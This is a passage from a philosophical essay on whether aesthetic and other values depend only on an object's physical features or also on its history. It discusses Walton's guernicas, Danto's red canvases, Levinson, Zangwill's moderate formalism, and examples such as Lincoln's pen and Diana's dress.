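His argument starts from the fact that we perceive works as belonging to kinds, which may be as broad as painting or as narrow as cubist painting. A viewer who perceives a picture *in* the category of cubist paintings does not work out from clues that it is cubist. Its features strike her together as a single recognisable look, which Walton called a *Gestalt*. Relative to any category, a perceptible feature of a work has one of three roles:

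- A *standard* feature counts towards membership, as flatness does for paintings.
- A *variable* feature counts neither for nor against membership, as the particular colours and shapes of a painting do.
- A *contra-standard* feature counts against membership, as a solid object sticking out of the canvas would for a painting.

A feature's role can change with the category. Cube-like shapes, for example, are standard for cubist paintings but variable for paintings in general. These roles affect how a work looks to us. We take standard features for granted, so nobody finds a landscape disappointing because the canvas is flat. Ransom adds that standard features can help a work look unified, while contra-standard ones can make it shocking. Walton's *psychological thesis* is the general claim that the aesthetic properties a work seems to have depend on its perceptible non-aesthetic features and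 on which of these are standard, variable or contra-standard for us.

### The guernicas

To support the thesis, Walton imagined a society that has no painting but has an established art form called *guernicas*. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface stands out from the wall like a relief map. Some surfaces are rolling and others are jagged. If members of this society came across Picasso's canvas, they would see it as a perfectly flat guernica.

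For us, the flatness of Picasso's canvas is standard and the figures on it are variable. The reverse is true for the other society, because every guernica has those figures. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton imagines that *Guernica*, which seems violent, dynamic, vital and disturbing to us, would strike them as cold, stark and lifeless, or serene and restful, or perhaps bland and boring. They would find its flatness its most striking and expressive feature, while the colour patches that hold our attention would mean little to them.

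Both groups can accurately see every line and colour on the canvas, and that it is flat. Neither has a false belief about its surface, yet it seems vital to one group and lifeless to the other. Many of the words Walton uses are also evaluative. Calling a picture dull or lifeless is usually a criticism, though a violent picture may be no better or worse than a serene one.

The example has two weaknesses as evidence. Walton was guessing how the other society would respond, and we can't check his guess by looking at *Guernica* again. Ransom points out that people learn to perceive works in a category by seeing many examples of it, and no guernicas exist for anyone to learn from. But the psychological thesis does not depend on this case. The Aesthetics Today blog post *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) says that Walton's article rests on a fallacy, but even it allows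 that a cubist painting might look confused to someone who sees it as painterly realism.

The other weakness is that Walton's story contains only one canvas. The audience varies while the object and its history stay fixed, so the story by itself supports only the view that appearances depend on who is looking. To test whether history matters, we need two matching objects with different histories. Suppose an artist in the other society moulds a perfectly flat guernica that matches Picasso's canvas molecule for molecule. If Picasso's canvas really is vital and the flat guernica really is lifeless, the object-only view is false of these properties. To reach that conclusion, Walton has to show that each canvas has a *correct* category and that these categories differ.

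### Four criteria for a correct category

Ransom says that without correct categories, the psychological thesis would lead to relativism about aesthetic properties. We could say only that *Guernica* is vital as a painting and lifeless as a guernica, much as a young elephant is small for an elephant and large for an animal. Walton thought that we claim more than this when we judge art, and that someone who calls a cubist painting a confused attempt at realism is mistaken about the painting.

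He proposed four considerations that favour perceiving a work in a given category. The table applies them to Picasso's canvas and its imaginary duplicate.

| What counts in favour of a category | Historical? | Picasso's canvas and the flat guernica |
|---|---|---|
| The work has many features that are standard for the category and few that are contra-standard | No | Same result for both |
| The work is better, or more interesting or pleasing, when people perceive it in the category | No | Same result for both |
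| The artist intended or expected people to perceive the work in the category | Yes | Painting for Picasso's canvas, guernica for the duplicate |
| The artist's society had established the category and recognised it | Yes | Painting for Picasso's canvas, guernica for the duplicate |

Because the two canvases are exactly alike, any category fits both equally well, and both would look equally good in it. Only the historical criteria can separate them. Walton also allowed that how someone made a work, which is another historical fact, can bear on how we should perceive it.

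The historical criteria also help rule out categories invented to make a work look better. Someone could invent a category in which an undistinguished picture looked like a masterpiece, and the picture might fit it perfectly. If all that mattered were how well the picture fit the category and how good it looked in it, we would have to call it a masterpiece, which Walton thought absurd. The artist's intentions and the categories of the artist's society give us grounds to reject the invented category.

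The whole theory fits into a short formula, though Walton didn't write it this way. Let S(x, C) be the aesthetic character that x seems to have when suitably trained people perceive it in category C, and let c(x) be the category in which it is correct to perceive x. The aesthetic character that x really has is then:

A(x) = S(x, c(x))

Two perceptually indistinguishable objects seem to have the same aesthetic character when perceived in the same category. They can therefore differ in aesthetic character only if their correct categories differ. If they are exact duplicates, only something outside the objects, such as their histories, can make their correct categories differ. Walton therefore concluded that nobody can discover a work's aesthetic properties merely by examining it. Nick Zangwill later resisted this conclusion in defense of a more moderate formalism.

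The formula also depends on people, because S describes how works seem to people with a certain training. If two groups had learned the same category and still saw the same canvas differently, the correct category would not determine which group was right. Walton's argument therefore makes aesthetic properties depend on a work's history as well as on its evaluators. It does not claim that every difference in history matters. If Picasso had painted a second, identical *Guernica* a week later, the correct category would presumably have been the same, and so would the aesthetic properties.

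The argument is least secure when the criteria conflict, because Walton gave no rule for weighing the four. Ransom mentions that viewers judged the first fauvist paintings by impressionist standards. She counts this as an error, and it seems to be one. But fauvism was not yet an established category, so the fourth criterion did not support perceiving the paintings as fauvist. That support had to come from the painters' intentions and the paintings' own features. Where the four criteria are evenly balanced, there may be no fact about whether a work is serene or lifeless. The guernica case avoids this difficulty because both historical criteria favor the same category. Savcic has since defended Walton's requirements and applied them to AI-generated images.

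### Walton's clarifications of 2020

Fifty years later, in *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton answered the contributors to the symposium and amended some details. He restated the two themes he had wanted to combine. A work's aesthetic properties depend on its historical context, but they are also perceptual, so we can still judge a painting by what we see in it if we perceive it correctly. He thought later writers had taken up the historical theme and neglected the perceptual one.

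He also distinguished the category in which it is correct to perceive a work from the category to which the work belongs. The four criteria concern correct perception, and he saw no good reason to suppose that the same criteria, with the same weights, decide membership. The two categories can differ. For example, he said in a note that it can be correct to hear a piece as composed by Brahms even if Brahms did not compose it. When the categories differ, the work's aesthetic properties depend on the one in which it is correct to perceive it.

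This helps to explain how history can enter the base through categories that we recognise by eye or ear. In 1970 Walton had restricted his argument to *perceptually distinguishable* categories, whose membership depends only on features that people can perceive in the normal way. Apparent etchings and music in the style of Brahms were such categories, whereas actual etchings and music by Brahms were not. Cavedon-Taylor reports that Brian Laetz argued in 2010 that this restriction made Walton more of a formalist than readers had assumed. But a category can be perceptible even if the facts that make it the *correct* one are historical. We can see a canvas as a painting or as a flat guernica, and Picasso's intentions help to determine which way is correct.

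Walton now thinks that some perceptible categories also depend on history. Part of what makes music Brahmsian is the lushness of its harmonies, and lushness is an aesthetic property. Whether a piece is lush probably depends on the categories in which it is correct to hear it, and so partly on historical circumstances. If so, whether it is Brahmsian also depends partly on those circumstances.

Ransom stresses that, for Walton, knowing a work's history is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceiving it in the right category. Someone who reads that a piece is twelve-tone music may still hear only noise, while someone who has heard a lot of twelve-tone music may hear the piece correctly without knowing its date or composer. Ransom explains this skill as perceptual learning, a lasting change in perception that comes from repeated exposure to examples. Historical knowledge helps indirectly,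 because historians and critics use it to choose which works museums and books show together. A viewer who learns from a biased sample will acquire a skewed category and make skewed judgements.

Walton largely accepts this account, but he adds that historical knowledge can give a viewer reason to check her perception. He compares this with ordinary sight. When someone sees a mountain goat in the distance, facts about the light and possible mirrors affect whether she should trust her eyes, but not whether the goat is there. Walton holds that facts about a painting's origin, however, help determine which aesthetic properties it has, whereas Goodman treated them as a guide to differences that a trained eye might find on the canvas.

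Walton says we rarely, if ever, see a picture as having a forged look, though some experts may recognise the look of a van Meegeren. But whether a work is forged can still affect which category is correct for it, and therefore which aesthetic properties it has. People also value authenticity for its own sake, but Walton would not call that an aesthetic value if the aesthetic is closely tied to the perceptual.

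Walton's theory allows a perfect forgery to be aesthetically inferior to the original without implying that it always is, as the copied *View of Toledo* shows. If El Greco's canvas is correctly seen as a landscape of his own time, its livid sky may be contra-standard and therefore startling. A modern copyist works in a society that has long known expressionist skies, so if the copy is correctly seen as a modern landscape, the same sky may be quite ordinary. But a forger normally intends viewers to see the picture as they would see an El Greco, and his society has an established category of paintings in El Greco's style. On these grounds the correct category could be the same for both canvases, and the copy would then be as startling and as beautiful as the original.

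Walton originally left out literature because readers do not perceive a poem's aesthetic properties with their senses. In 2020 he mostly accepted Stacie Friend's proposal for including it. A story can strike a reader as witty or ironic without any inference, and how it strikes her may depend on whether she experiences it as, say, a detective story. If so, two identical texts could differ in wit because they are correctly read in different genres.

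### Danto's red canvases

Arthur Danto described works whose differences cannot be seen on the canvas. His book *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) opens with a set of red squares that look exactly alike. Danto (1989) recalls in *Narratives of the End of Art* that they included a historical painting, a psychological portrait, a still life, a landscape and a minimalist abstraction. The historical painting comes from Kierkegaard, who described a picture of the Israelites crossing the Red Sea that was just an expanse of red. The artist explained that the Israelites had already crossed and the Egyptians had drowned. Hyperallergic's *Philosophy of Aesthetics That's Actually Fun to Read* lists other squares by title: the Moscow landscape "Red Square", the Buddhist work "Nirvana" and the still life "Red Table Cloth".

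Danto used two more red surfaces to test what makes something art. One is a canvas that Giorgione prepared with a red ground but died before he could paint on. Danto included it to counter the idea that a great artist's hand is enough to make something a work of art. The other is a red square that nobody in particular painted and that is not a work of art. Danto thought that the difference between the still life and the landscape must be of another kind than the difference between either of them and the plain red square.

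Danto used the squares mainly to show that two things can look the same but differ in meaning, and that one can be art while the other is not. In *Ontology, Criticism, and the Riddle of Art Versus Non-Art*, Danto (2008) called the book a work of ontology and held that a work of art must have a meaning and embody it. But things that differ in meaning can still be equal in value. The Moscow landscape and the tablecloth might be equally dull, just as two sentences about different subjects can be equally well written. Danto required only that the squares be indistinguishable by eye, so to use them against Moore, we have to add that they also match chemically.

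Danto's 1974 article contains better evidence of a difference in value. He compares a gallery piece that consists only of primed canvas with an identical canvas that is waiting for a painter. Critics might call the gallery piece empty, which would be an aesthetic judgement. The unused canvas is empty only in the sense that nobody has painted on it yet, and it would be a mistake to criticise it for that. If emptiness is a fault in a work of art, the gallery piece has a fault that its duplicate lacks, although the duplicate is not a better work because it is not a work of art.

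Danto then turns to *The Polish Rider*, a painting of a solitary horseman that he attributes to Rembrandt and calls a work of vision and depth. He imagines spinning paint and varnish in a centrifuge so that, by chance, they splatter a canvas with an exact likeness of the picture. In his view the splatter is neither deep nor searching, and is not even the kind of thing that could have a meaning. If Danto is right, the two objects differ in depth, a recognised merit, so depth does not depend on the object alone.

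A formalist could answer that the splatter *is* deep, because it would reward contemplation just as well as Rembrandt's canvas. Danto's best reply is that some praise assumes somebody meant what we see. We call *The Polish Rider* searching partly because we think the rider's silence and the strange buildings came from somebody's thought about a human destiny. In the splatter, nobody drew the horse's hoof or chose to place the rider in front of those buildings, so "searching" describes it badly, though "harmonious" might describe it perfectly well.

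The same reasoning can make the red squares differ in merit. Kierkegaard's Red Sea has a wit that the tablecloth lacks, because it meets the demand for a grand historical scene by choosing the moment when nothing is left to see. A critic who thinks wit can be a merit in a painting may therefore prefer one red square to another. Formalists will say the joke belongs to the title and the idea, not the painted surface. This objection is about what counts as part of the work. Even if they are right, they must still admit that the work of art, as Danto understands it, can be better than its duplicate.

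Danto found a less fanciful case in 1980s New York, where Mike Bidlo painted copies of the Italian still-life painter Giorgio Morandi without trying to deceive anyone. A Bidlo may resemble a Morandi as closely as one Morandi resembles another. Yet Danto says that the delicate terms critics use for Morandi apply at best to what Bidlo's picture *shows*. In the same way, "foggy" describes the landscape Turner depicts, not the painting itself. Bidlo's subject is Morandi's paintings rather than the bottles and boxes in them. A critic could accept all this and still rank the two equally, but she would have to give different reasons for admiring them.

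In *Aesthetic Responses and Works of Art* (1981), Danto argued that our responses to two indiscernible things must differ when we know that only one is art. He inferred that concepts must shape aesthetic response, which would make it hard to treat as a form of sense perception. This inference relies on a sharp line between what we see and what we know. Rose and Nanay reply that knowledge and past experience deeply influence how the brain processes what reaches the eye. If they are right, informed viewers might literally see two red squares differently, and Danto's examples would support a view closer to Walton's. On either account, viewers respond differently to the two objects, but this does not yet show that one is better.

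Danto's cases help least against formalism on the question of beauty. The red squares all look the same colour, and his descriptions don't suggest that the landscape is a lovelier red than the tablecloth. In his 1974 article he explicitly set aside the enjoyment of style, touch, paint and form, because he wanted a theory that would cover a blank canvas as well as *The Polish Rider*.

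## How much history belongs in the base of aesthetic properties, 1984 to 2020

In *What a Musical Work Is* (1980), Jerrold Levinson imagined the notes of existing works written earlier by other composers. If Richard Strauss had written the notes of Schoenberg's *Pierrot Lunaire* (1912) in 1897, Levinson argued, his piece would be more bizarre and more anguished than Schoenberg's, against the music of the 1890s. Levinson also imagined Beethoven writing the notes of an early piano sonata by Brahms. Beethoven's sonata could not show the influence of Liszt, as Brahms's does, and Levinson thought it would have a visionary quality that Brahms's lacks. He concluded that a musical work is more than a structure of sounds, since two works could share that structure and still differ.

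Fokt (2013), in *A Critique of Moderate Formalism*, offers a similar case. Penderecki's *St Luke Passion* uses dense clusters of notes and intervals smaller than a semitone, and Fokt finds it mysterious and sublime. He thinks that if the sixteenth-century composer Clemens non Papa had written the same music, Clemens's contemporaries would have found it boisterous and terrifying. But the example changes the audience along with the date. To isolate the date, we need one listener who compares two pieces that sound the same and knows when each was written. A formalist will deny that she ought to hear more anguish in the earlier piece.

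### Structure and context

In "Aesthetic Supervenience" (1984), Levinson turned the idea into a claim about the base. Pérez (2015), in *Dificultades para la superveniencia estética*, sets out the kinds of attribute he distinguished:

- *Structural* attributes are intrinsic, perceptible and non-aesthetic, such as a painting's shapes and colours.
- *Sub-structural* attributes are physical but too fine for the eye, such as the chemistry of a pigment or a difference in length that only a ruler would reveal.
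- *Contextual* attributes are relations to the surrounding art, such as a work's author, history and school.

Levinson's thesis is that if two objects differ aesthetically, but not contextually or in purely sub-structural ways, then they must differ structurally. Write ≈S, ≈U and ≈C for likeness in structure, sub-structure and context. For any possible x and y, the thesis is equivalent to:

(x ≈S y and x ≈U y and x ≈C y) → x ≈A y

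Levinson's thesis puts structural, sub-structural and contextual attributes in the base on the same terms, although his wording makes structure look like the base and the rest like background conditions, and Pérez describes the base as structural. Strauss's *Pierrot* is therefore not a counterexample, because its context differs from that of Schoenberg's. Context also answers two objections that Robert Wicks raised in 1988, that a work's title and its genre can matter aesthetically. Wicks later added that the shadows in the Mona Lisa's smile seem to depend on differences too fine to count as structural, but the base includes such differences as sub-structural attributes.

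Levinson's claim that a perfect duplicate in the same context must share the original's aesthetic character is weaker than Moore's, which required a duplicate to keep its value under any causal laws. According to Pérez, Levinson held that aesthetic properties are objective and cannot be deduced from non-aesthetic ones. On this view, contingent principles connect a thing's physical features to how it appears, and how it appears to its aesthetic character. If those principles had been different, a perfect duplicate in the same context might have had a different aesthetic character.

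Gregory Currie likewise divided the differences that matter aesthetically into structural and art-historical ones. A work has its art-historical properties through its relations to the artist, to other works and to the community that produced it. Currie held that a work's other properties settle which aesthetic properties it has. Size doesn't settle shape in this way, although nothing can have a shape without having a size. Pérez reports that Currie counted being an original rather than a copy as relevant, even when the two match molecule for molecule. On his view, El Greco's *View of Toledo* and a perfect copy of it may therefore differ aesthetically.

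### Zangwill's moderate formalism

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Formalism*, many philosophers thought that Walton and Danto had refuted formalism, but interest in it revived in the early twenty-first century. Nick Zangwill did much to revive it by conceding part of the case against it. His *Un formalismo estético viable* (2010), the Spanish version of a 1999 article, first divides non-aesthetic properties into two groups. *Narrow* properties are sensory properties, physical properties that involve no relation to other things or times, and any dispositions to provoke responses that may be part of what aesthetic properties are. *Broad* properties are all the rest, including the history of a work's production.

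*Formal* aesthetic properties depend only on narrow properties, while *non-formal* ones depend partly on broad ones. If N stands for narrow properties and H for the relevant history and function, Zangwill's view implies two supervenience claims:

Formal properties F: x ≈N y → x ≈F y

Non-formal properties G: (x ≈N y and x ≈H y) → x ≈G y

Extreme formalists think all aesthetic properties are formal, and anti-formalists think none are. Moderate formalists think that some are and some are not, and that certain works have only formal ones. Zangwill's narrow base is wider than Moore's because it can include a thing's dispositions to produce responses in people. He included these dispositions so that someone who thinks beauty is a power to please could still be a formalist.

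Zangwill explains the role of history with Kant's idea of *dependent beauty*, the beauty a thing has as a thing with a certain function. Evolution gives a feather its function, and an artist's intentions give a work of art its function. A stone has no function, so it can have only *free beauty*, which doesn't require one. When a picture is beautiful as a picture of a tree, its beauty is more than that of an attractive design that also shows a tree. What the picture shows depends partly on what the painter meant it to show, so its beauty depends partly on its history. In Pérez's example, the same piece of marble might be beautiful as a statue of Artemis but dreadful as a statue of Aphrodite.

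Clive Bell and Roger Fry, the leading British formalists of the early twentieth century, denied that what a picture represents matters aesthetically. Zangwill answers that people call both abstract designs and representations beautiful, elegant and delicate. If Bell and Fry were right, many of these ordinary judgements would be mistaken, and Zangwill finds no good argument in their work that they are. This puts the burden of proof on Bell and Fry, but it does not refute a formalist willing to call these judgements mistaken.

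Fokt uses the *View of Toledo* to illustrate both halves of the theory. The painting's sharp colour contrasts, blurred contours and elongated shapes give it the formal property of being mysterious. It is also an inaccurate picture of a real city, painted in late sixteenth-century Spain. These facts, together with its visible features, give it the non-formal property of being disturbing.

Suppose a painter who has never heard of Toledo happens to produce a molecular duplicate as a picture of an imaginary city. On Zangwill's view, the duplicate must be just as mysterious. But it doesn't distort any real place, so it may lack whatever part of the original's disturbing quality comes from that distortion. The forger's copy is closer to the original in this respect, because the forger means it to depict Toledo. If history matters only through function, the forgery may match the original in both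 its formal and non-formal properties, while the accidental duplicate does not.

The same applies to buildings. Zangwill thinks that a mosque can be beautiful partly because it expresses its religious function, and Fokt adds that people would probably judge the same structure differently if it were a post office. An observer who doesn't know the building's function can still admire it as an abstract sculpture, but will miss some of its beauty.

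Moderate formalism conflicts most directly with Levinson over purely instrumental music. Beethoven's imaginary sonata and Brahms's real one contain the same arrangement of sounds, so for a moderate formalist they must have the same formal beauty. Zangwill can admit that Beethoven's would be more original, because he thinks originality can matter to understanding a work without being aesthetically relevant. It is harder to say whether being visionary is an aesthetic property, and Pérez objects that formalists need a way to decide this without assuming their own theory. Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he exhibited as art, is audacious, while an identical urinal in a washroom is not, but it would be circular for formalists to exclude audacity from the aesthetic because it depends on history.

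Zangwill relies instead on a list of clear cases, such as beauty, elegance, balance and delicacy. The list supports him on the elegance of a Bach fugue, which doesn't seem to depend on when the fugue was written. It gives him little support on "visionary" or "anguished", the words on which Levinson's examples depend.

### Changes in taste

Fokt argues that history affects the aesthetic properties of every work, including fugues and abstract paintings. Nineteenth-century listeners accepted as consonant many intervals that sixteenth-century listeners had heard as dissonant. Vasari and Petrarch despised medieval art. The features that make paintings elegant also seem to have changed, from the muted colours and complicated composition of a Caravaggio to the absence of any representation in Malevich's *Black Square*. If elegance depended only on narrow properties, Fokt says, most people would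 have been wrong about most works for most of history.

Zangwill argues in defence that what we need to *detect* a property may not be part of that property. We use a Geiger counter to find out whether a rock is radioactive, but the counter is no part of what makes the rock radioactive. Similarly, critics may need to know many other works to judge whether one is elegant, even if its elegance depends on none of them. Fokt replies that an aesthetic Geiger counter would need recalibrating for every style and period.

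Fokt's evidence does not support putting a work's production history in the base. A medieval altarpiece had the same maker, date and purpose in Vasari's time as it has today. If it was inelegant then and is elegant now, the difference must come from its audience. Zangwill's narrow base may already include dispositions to affect an audience, although he would have to say which audience counts. Fokt allows that people's perception of art may have changed rather than the art itself, in which case the altarpiece's elegance may not have changed.

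### The triviality objection

Currie saw in 1990 that a generous base creates a problem. If the base includes a work's structure, its artist, its community and all its relations of influence and precedence to other works, it is hard to see how two different works could have the same base. The claim that works with the same base have the same aesthetic properties would then apply only to a work compared with itself. John MacKinnon complained in 2001 that such a claim is true but vacuous, since it amounts to saying that a thing in its context has the character it has.

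The difficulty is easy to state formally. Suppose that, within any one world, only a single work can have a given base:

∀w ∀x∈w ∀y∈w (x ≈B y → x = y)

If no two works share the same base B, every property of works weakly supervenes on B. A painting's beauty does, but so do its price and the number of people who looked at it last Tuesday. We would therefore learn nothing about beauty in particular from its supervenience on such a base. Moore had noticed a similar problem when he refused to count the uniqueness of every beautiful thing as proof that beauty is intrinsic.

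Pérez presents the problem as a dilemma. If the base contains only intrinsic physical properties, Danto's red squares and Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, which look like ordinary supermarket cartons, show that aesthetic supervenience is false. If the base also contains relations, she finds no clear place to stop adding them, and the thesis becomes trivial.

Zangwill points out that the dispute can also become empty if intrinsic properties count as formal. A work's origin may be essential to it, and so in a sense intrinsic to the *work*, though not to the canvas. Every aesthetic property of the work would then be formal, however much it depended on history. The dispute has substance only if we compare canvases or sound structures, as in the example of the copied *Toledo*.

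### Possible duplicates and a narrower base

One reply is that supervenience covers merely possible works as well as actual ones. Even if no two works in our world share a base, we can compare a work with itself in a world where its later history went differently. Pérez describes a future in which nobody cares about the art of the past and the *Winged Victory of Samothrace* gathers dust in a closed Louvre. Many people feel that the statue would still be beautiful. If beauty strongly supervenes on structure and production history, they are right, since neither has changed. The same does not follow for the statue's price, which could differ between two such worlds. The claim about beauty has content because it rules out any effect of later taste.

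This reply shows that the claim is not empty, provided that the base does not include everything that ever happens to the work. But the resulting claim is of little use to a critic, because it never requires her to treat two actual works alike and its support comes from imagined cases on which people disagree. For example, somebody who thinks that beauty depends on its audience may not be at all inclined to think that the forgotten *Victory* is beautiful.

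The other reply is to put less history in the base. Currie proposed including only the properties that specify a work's power to affect us psychologically, through thought or feeling. Pérez objects that this excludes nothing, because almost anything can affect us, including other people's opinions of the work. A better limit is to include only historical facts that affect how it is *correct* to perceive the work, as Walton's criteria for categories suggest. Gossip about a painter's debts may affect how a visitor feels about a landscape, but it doesn't change the category in which she should see it.

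With this limit, actual works can share a base. Hare's P and Q, for example, will normally have the same correct category, so a critic who calls one serene must call the other serene too. The limit also need not be circular. Of Walton's criteria, only the historical ones can separate exact duplicates, and historians can apply those without first deciding which object is better.

The narrower base is the better reply because it gives the supervenience claim consequences for actual objects, but it leaves out some merits that depend on history. Suppose two painters in the same movement independently produce matching canvases a year apart. Both canvases belong in the same category, but only the earlier one may be original, so originality does not supervene on the narrower base. A defender of that base has to treat originality as an artistic merit rather than an aesthetic one, or give it a separate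 base that includes dates. The second option seems better because it doesn't require deciding which merits to call "aesthetic".

Robert Fudge made a comparable move, but with the aesthetic properties rather than their base. In *A Vindication of Strong Aesthetic Supervenience* (2005), he identifies three conditions that many aesthetic properties meet, and defends strong supervenience only for those properties. Pérez complains that he argues mainly by answering objections, as if supervenience were the default view. She thinks its defenders should give positive reasons for it.

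### Bases that include the perceiver

In 2012 Darren Hudson Hick proposed that an individual work's aesthetic properties depend on its formal or structural properties, a claim of strong supervenience. He also proposed that aesthetic properties reduce to powers to produce particular aesthetic effects in suitable perceivers under suitable conditions. In *Aesthetic Properties as Powers* (2017), Simoniti defends a related view but thinks we perceive aesthetic properties as less steady than colours.

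The implications of Hick's proposal for Levinson's cases depend on who counts as a suitable listener. If the same listeners are suitable for every piece, and what they know about its date makes no difference, then Strauss's *Pierrot* and Schoenberg's have the same powers and are equally anguished. If the suitable listeners for Strauss's piece are those trained on the music of the 1890s, the two pieces may differ. But then structure alone doesn't determine a work's aesthetic properties, because whose responses count depends partly on its date. Anyone who reduces aesthetic properties to powers has to choose between these results.

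Benovsky explicitly includes both history and evaluators in the base. He says that exact duplicates could differ aesthetically because they come from different periods. Roger Scruton had objected to supervenience on the grounds that the same work can be sad in one context and joyful in another without any change in its basic features. Benovsky answers by adding the context of evaluation to the base, including the evaluator's trained taste. He suggests that this matters most in nature, where there is no artist. A sunrise watched from a comfortable living room may differ aesthetically from the same sunrise watched from the summit of the Matterhorn after hours of climbing, and the difference lies in the perceiver.

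This answers Scruton, but a philosopher who adds a property to the base whenever two duplicates seem to differ can never be proved wrong. The wider base is informative only if he says in advance which differences between evaluators count. Otherwise the living room and the mountain would be two more contexts, and the sunrise would have whatever character it has in each.

Benovsky's preferred relation, grounding, avoids one part of the triviality objection because a grounding explanation can be true of a unique work. The *View of Toledo* can be disturbing partly because it distorts a real city, even if no other painting shares its base. But Benovsky uses the same base for grounding as for supervenience, and he treats grounding as primitive, meaning that it cannot be defined in other terms. Adopting grounding therefore does not settle how much history belongs in the base.

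## Things valued for their own sake because of their past, 1983 to 2022

The claim that two things can be alike now but differ in worth because of their pasts is more familiar from arguments about property than about art. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) contrasts two ways of judging whether a distribution of goods is just. Under a *current time-slice* principle, justice depends only on how much each person has. A utilitarian who compares distributions by their total utility applies such a principle. Under a *historical* principle, justice also depends on how people came to have what they have.

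If I have ten and you have five, the distribution has the same structure as one in which I have five and you have ten. A time-slice principle must therefore count the two as equally just. Nozick thinks most people reject this. When they judge a society that keeps murderers in prison, they consider more than how little the prisoners have. He also imagines a socialist who believes workers are entitled to what they produce. If the owners of capital received the shares the workers ought to have, and the workers received the owners' shares, the amounts would be the ones the socialist wanted, but he would not be satisfied.

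In these examples the people change places, so who has what changes along with the history. In a case of theft, the history can differ while everyone's holdings stay the same. A thief's victims could have given him the same money as a present, and everyone would then have what they have now. If the victims never notice the theft, even their feelings may be the same. But they did not give him the money, so he isn't entitled to it. Nozick uses the case to show where an analogy between justice and logic fails. Legitimate transfers preserve justice much as valid inferences preserve truth. But while a conclusion is true if somebody *could* have validly derived it from true premises, a holding can be unjust even if its owner could have acquired it legitimately. If he is right, justice does not supervene on people's holdings alone, but also depends on how they actually acquired them.

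Nozick's best-known example supports a stronger claim. It begins with whatever distribution the reader considers just. A million people then each choose to pay twenty-five cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The original pattern is gone, but nobody took anything from anybody, and Nozick asks who could complain. A critic can answer that people's original shares never came with an unlimited right to transfer them. She can still accept that history matters, because she may think a just distribution needs both a decent pattern and a clean history. Nozick counts distribution according to moral merit as a principle that is both historical and patterned.

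All this concerns the justice of a whole distribution. Someone could accept everything Nozick says about theft and still hold that no *object* is better because of its past. A stolen coin, for example, is as good a coin as any other. A counterexample would have to be an object that is valuable for its own sake partly because of what happened to it.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Moore equated the value a thing has for its own sake with the value it has in itself, which left no room for things valued for their own sake because of their past. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) argued that this confuses two distinctions. Both concern the goodness that makes a thing worth choosing, not the moral worth of people or their actions. Goodness is *intrinsic* if its source is the thing itself, and *extrinsic* if its source is elsewhere. Separately, we value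 a thing as an end if we value it for its own sake, and as a means if we value it for the sake of something else. The opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", not "instrumental", and something could be good as an end even though its goodness comes from outside it.

Korsgaard's model was Kant's account of happiness. People want happiness for its own sake, yet Kant held that it is good only when a good will accompanies it. Korsgaard thinks happiness becomes good because a person of good will chooses it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, thinks instead that Kant's main reason for this condition was desert, since Kant wrote that an impartial spectator could take no delight in the uninterrupted prosperity of someone without a good will. On either reading, two people could be happy in exactly the same way and only one person's happiness would be good.

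Korsgaard thought conflating the contrasts makes goodness either too subjective or too mysterious. If having intrinsic value just means being somebody's end, then whatever people happen to want for its own sake is intrinsically good. If instead every good end must be good in itself, its goodness doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about it. She wanted a position between these, on which some ends are good because people take an interest in them.

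Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept her conclusion that final value need not be intrinsic, but they reject this argument for it. They point out that the "source" of a thing's value could mean the properties that make the thing good, on which its value supervenes. It could also mean whatever gives those properties the power to make it good, which they call the *constitutive grounds* of its value. In chess, the position on the board settles whether a move is legal, but only because people have adopted certain conventions. Similarly, our desires might confer value on a landscape that we desire purely for its internal features. Its value would then come from us but still supervene on the landscape alone.

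The distinction matters for the four candidate bases because evaluators can create value without belonging to the base. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add that our actual desires might give things value even in possible worlds where nobody has those desires. If so, an exact duplicate of the landscape would be just as valuable in a world of people who found it dull. To refute Moore, then, one has to find something that is good for its own sake *in virtue of* a relation, not just say that value comes from our interest in things.

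### The coat, the pen and the dress

Korsgaard concluded that people can value mink coats, handsome china and enamelled frying pans for their own sake, on condition that they are useful. In a passage that Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, she observes that people who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if parkas kept out the cold better. Someone might list a mink coat among the things he has always wanted, along with adventure, travel and peace of mind. But if human beings did not feel the cold, nobody would care about coats at all.

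In 1998, Shelly Kagan gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen's practical use is long over, but Kagan suggested that we could now reasonably value it for its own sake because of its history, and that the world "is richer for the existence of the pen". We would have no such reason to value an identical pen from the same workshop that Lincoln had not used.

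The third case, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen introduced, is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is valuable only as a means, because it gives admirers an indirect connection with her. They reply that a wish for this connection may explain why people came to value the dress, but that doesn't show people value it as a means to the connection. They compare the dress with John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that no human has touched. People can value the wilderness even if they could never visit it, so its value to them can't be that it brings them into contact with something untouched.

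Later examples include Napoleon's hat, a gun from the battle of Verdun and a rare stamp. All of them involve a thing's relations to other things, but only some involve its past, and only some allow two exact duplicates in the same world to differ in value.

| Case | What its value is supposed to rest on | Could an exact duplicate in the same world be worth less? |
|---|---|---|
| Mink coat | Its usefulness against the cold | No, because the duplicate is just as warm |
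| Rare stamp | How few others there are | No, because the duplicate is just as rare |
| Lincoln's pen | Its use in signing the Proclamation | Yes |
| Diana's dress | Its having belonged to her | Yes |
| Untouched wilderness | The absence of human interference | Yes, if people had planted the duplicate |

The coat and the stamp count against Moore because their value could change in other circumstances. Monroe Beardsley noted in 1965 that the Post Office could remove a rare stamp's value, without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. He inferred that people do not value it for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this assumes the point in dispute, that a thing's value for its own sake must survive such changes. But two matching stamps are equally rare, so rarity can't favour one over the other. Only the pen, the dress and the wilderness bear on how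 a thing was made or what happened to it later, and only they resemble the *View of Toledo* and its copy.

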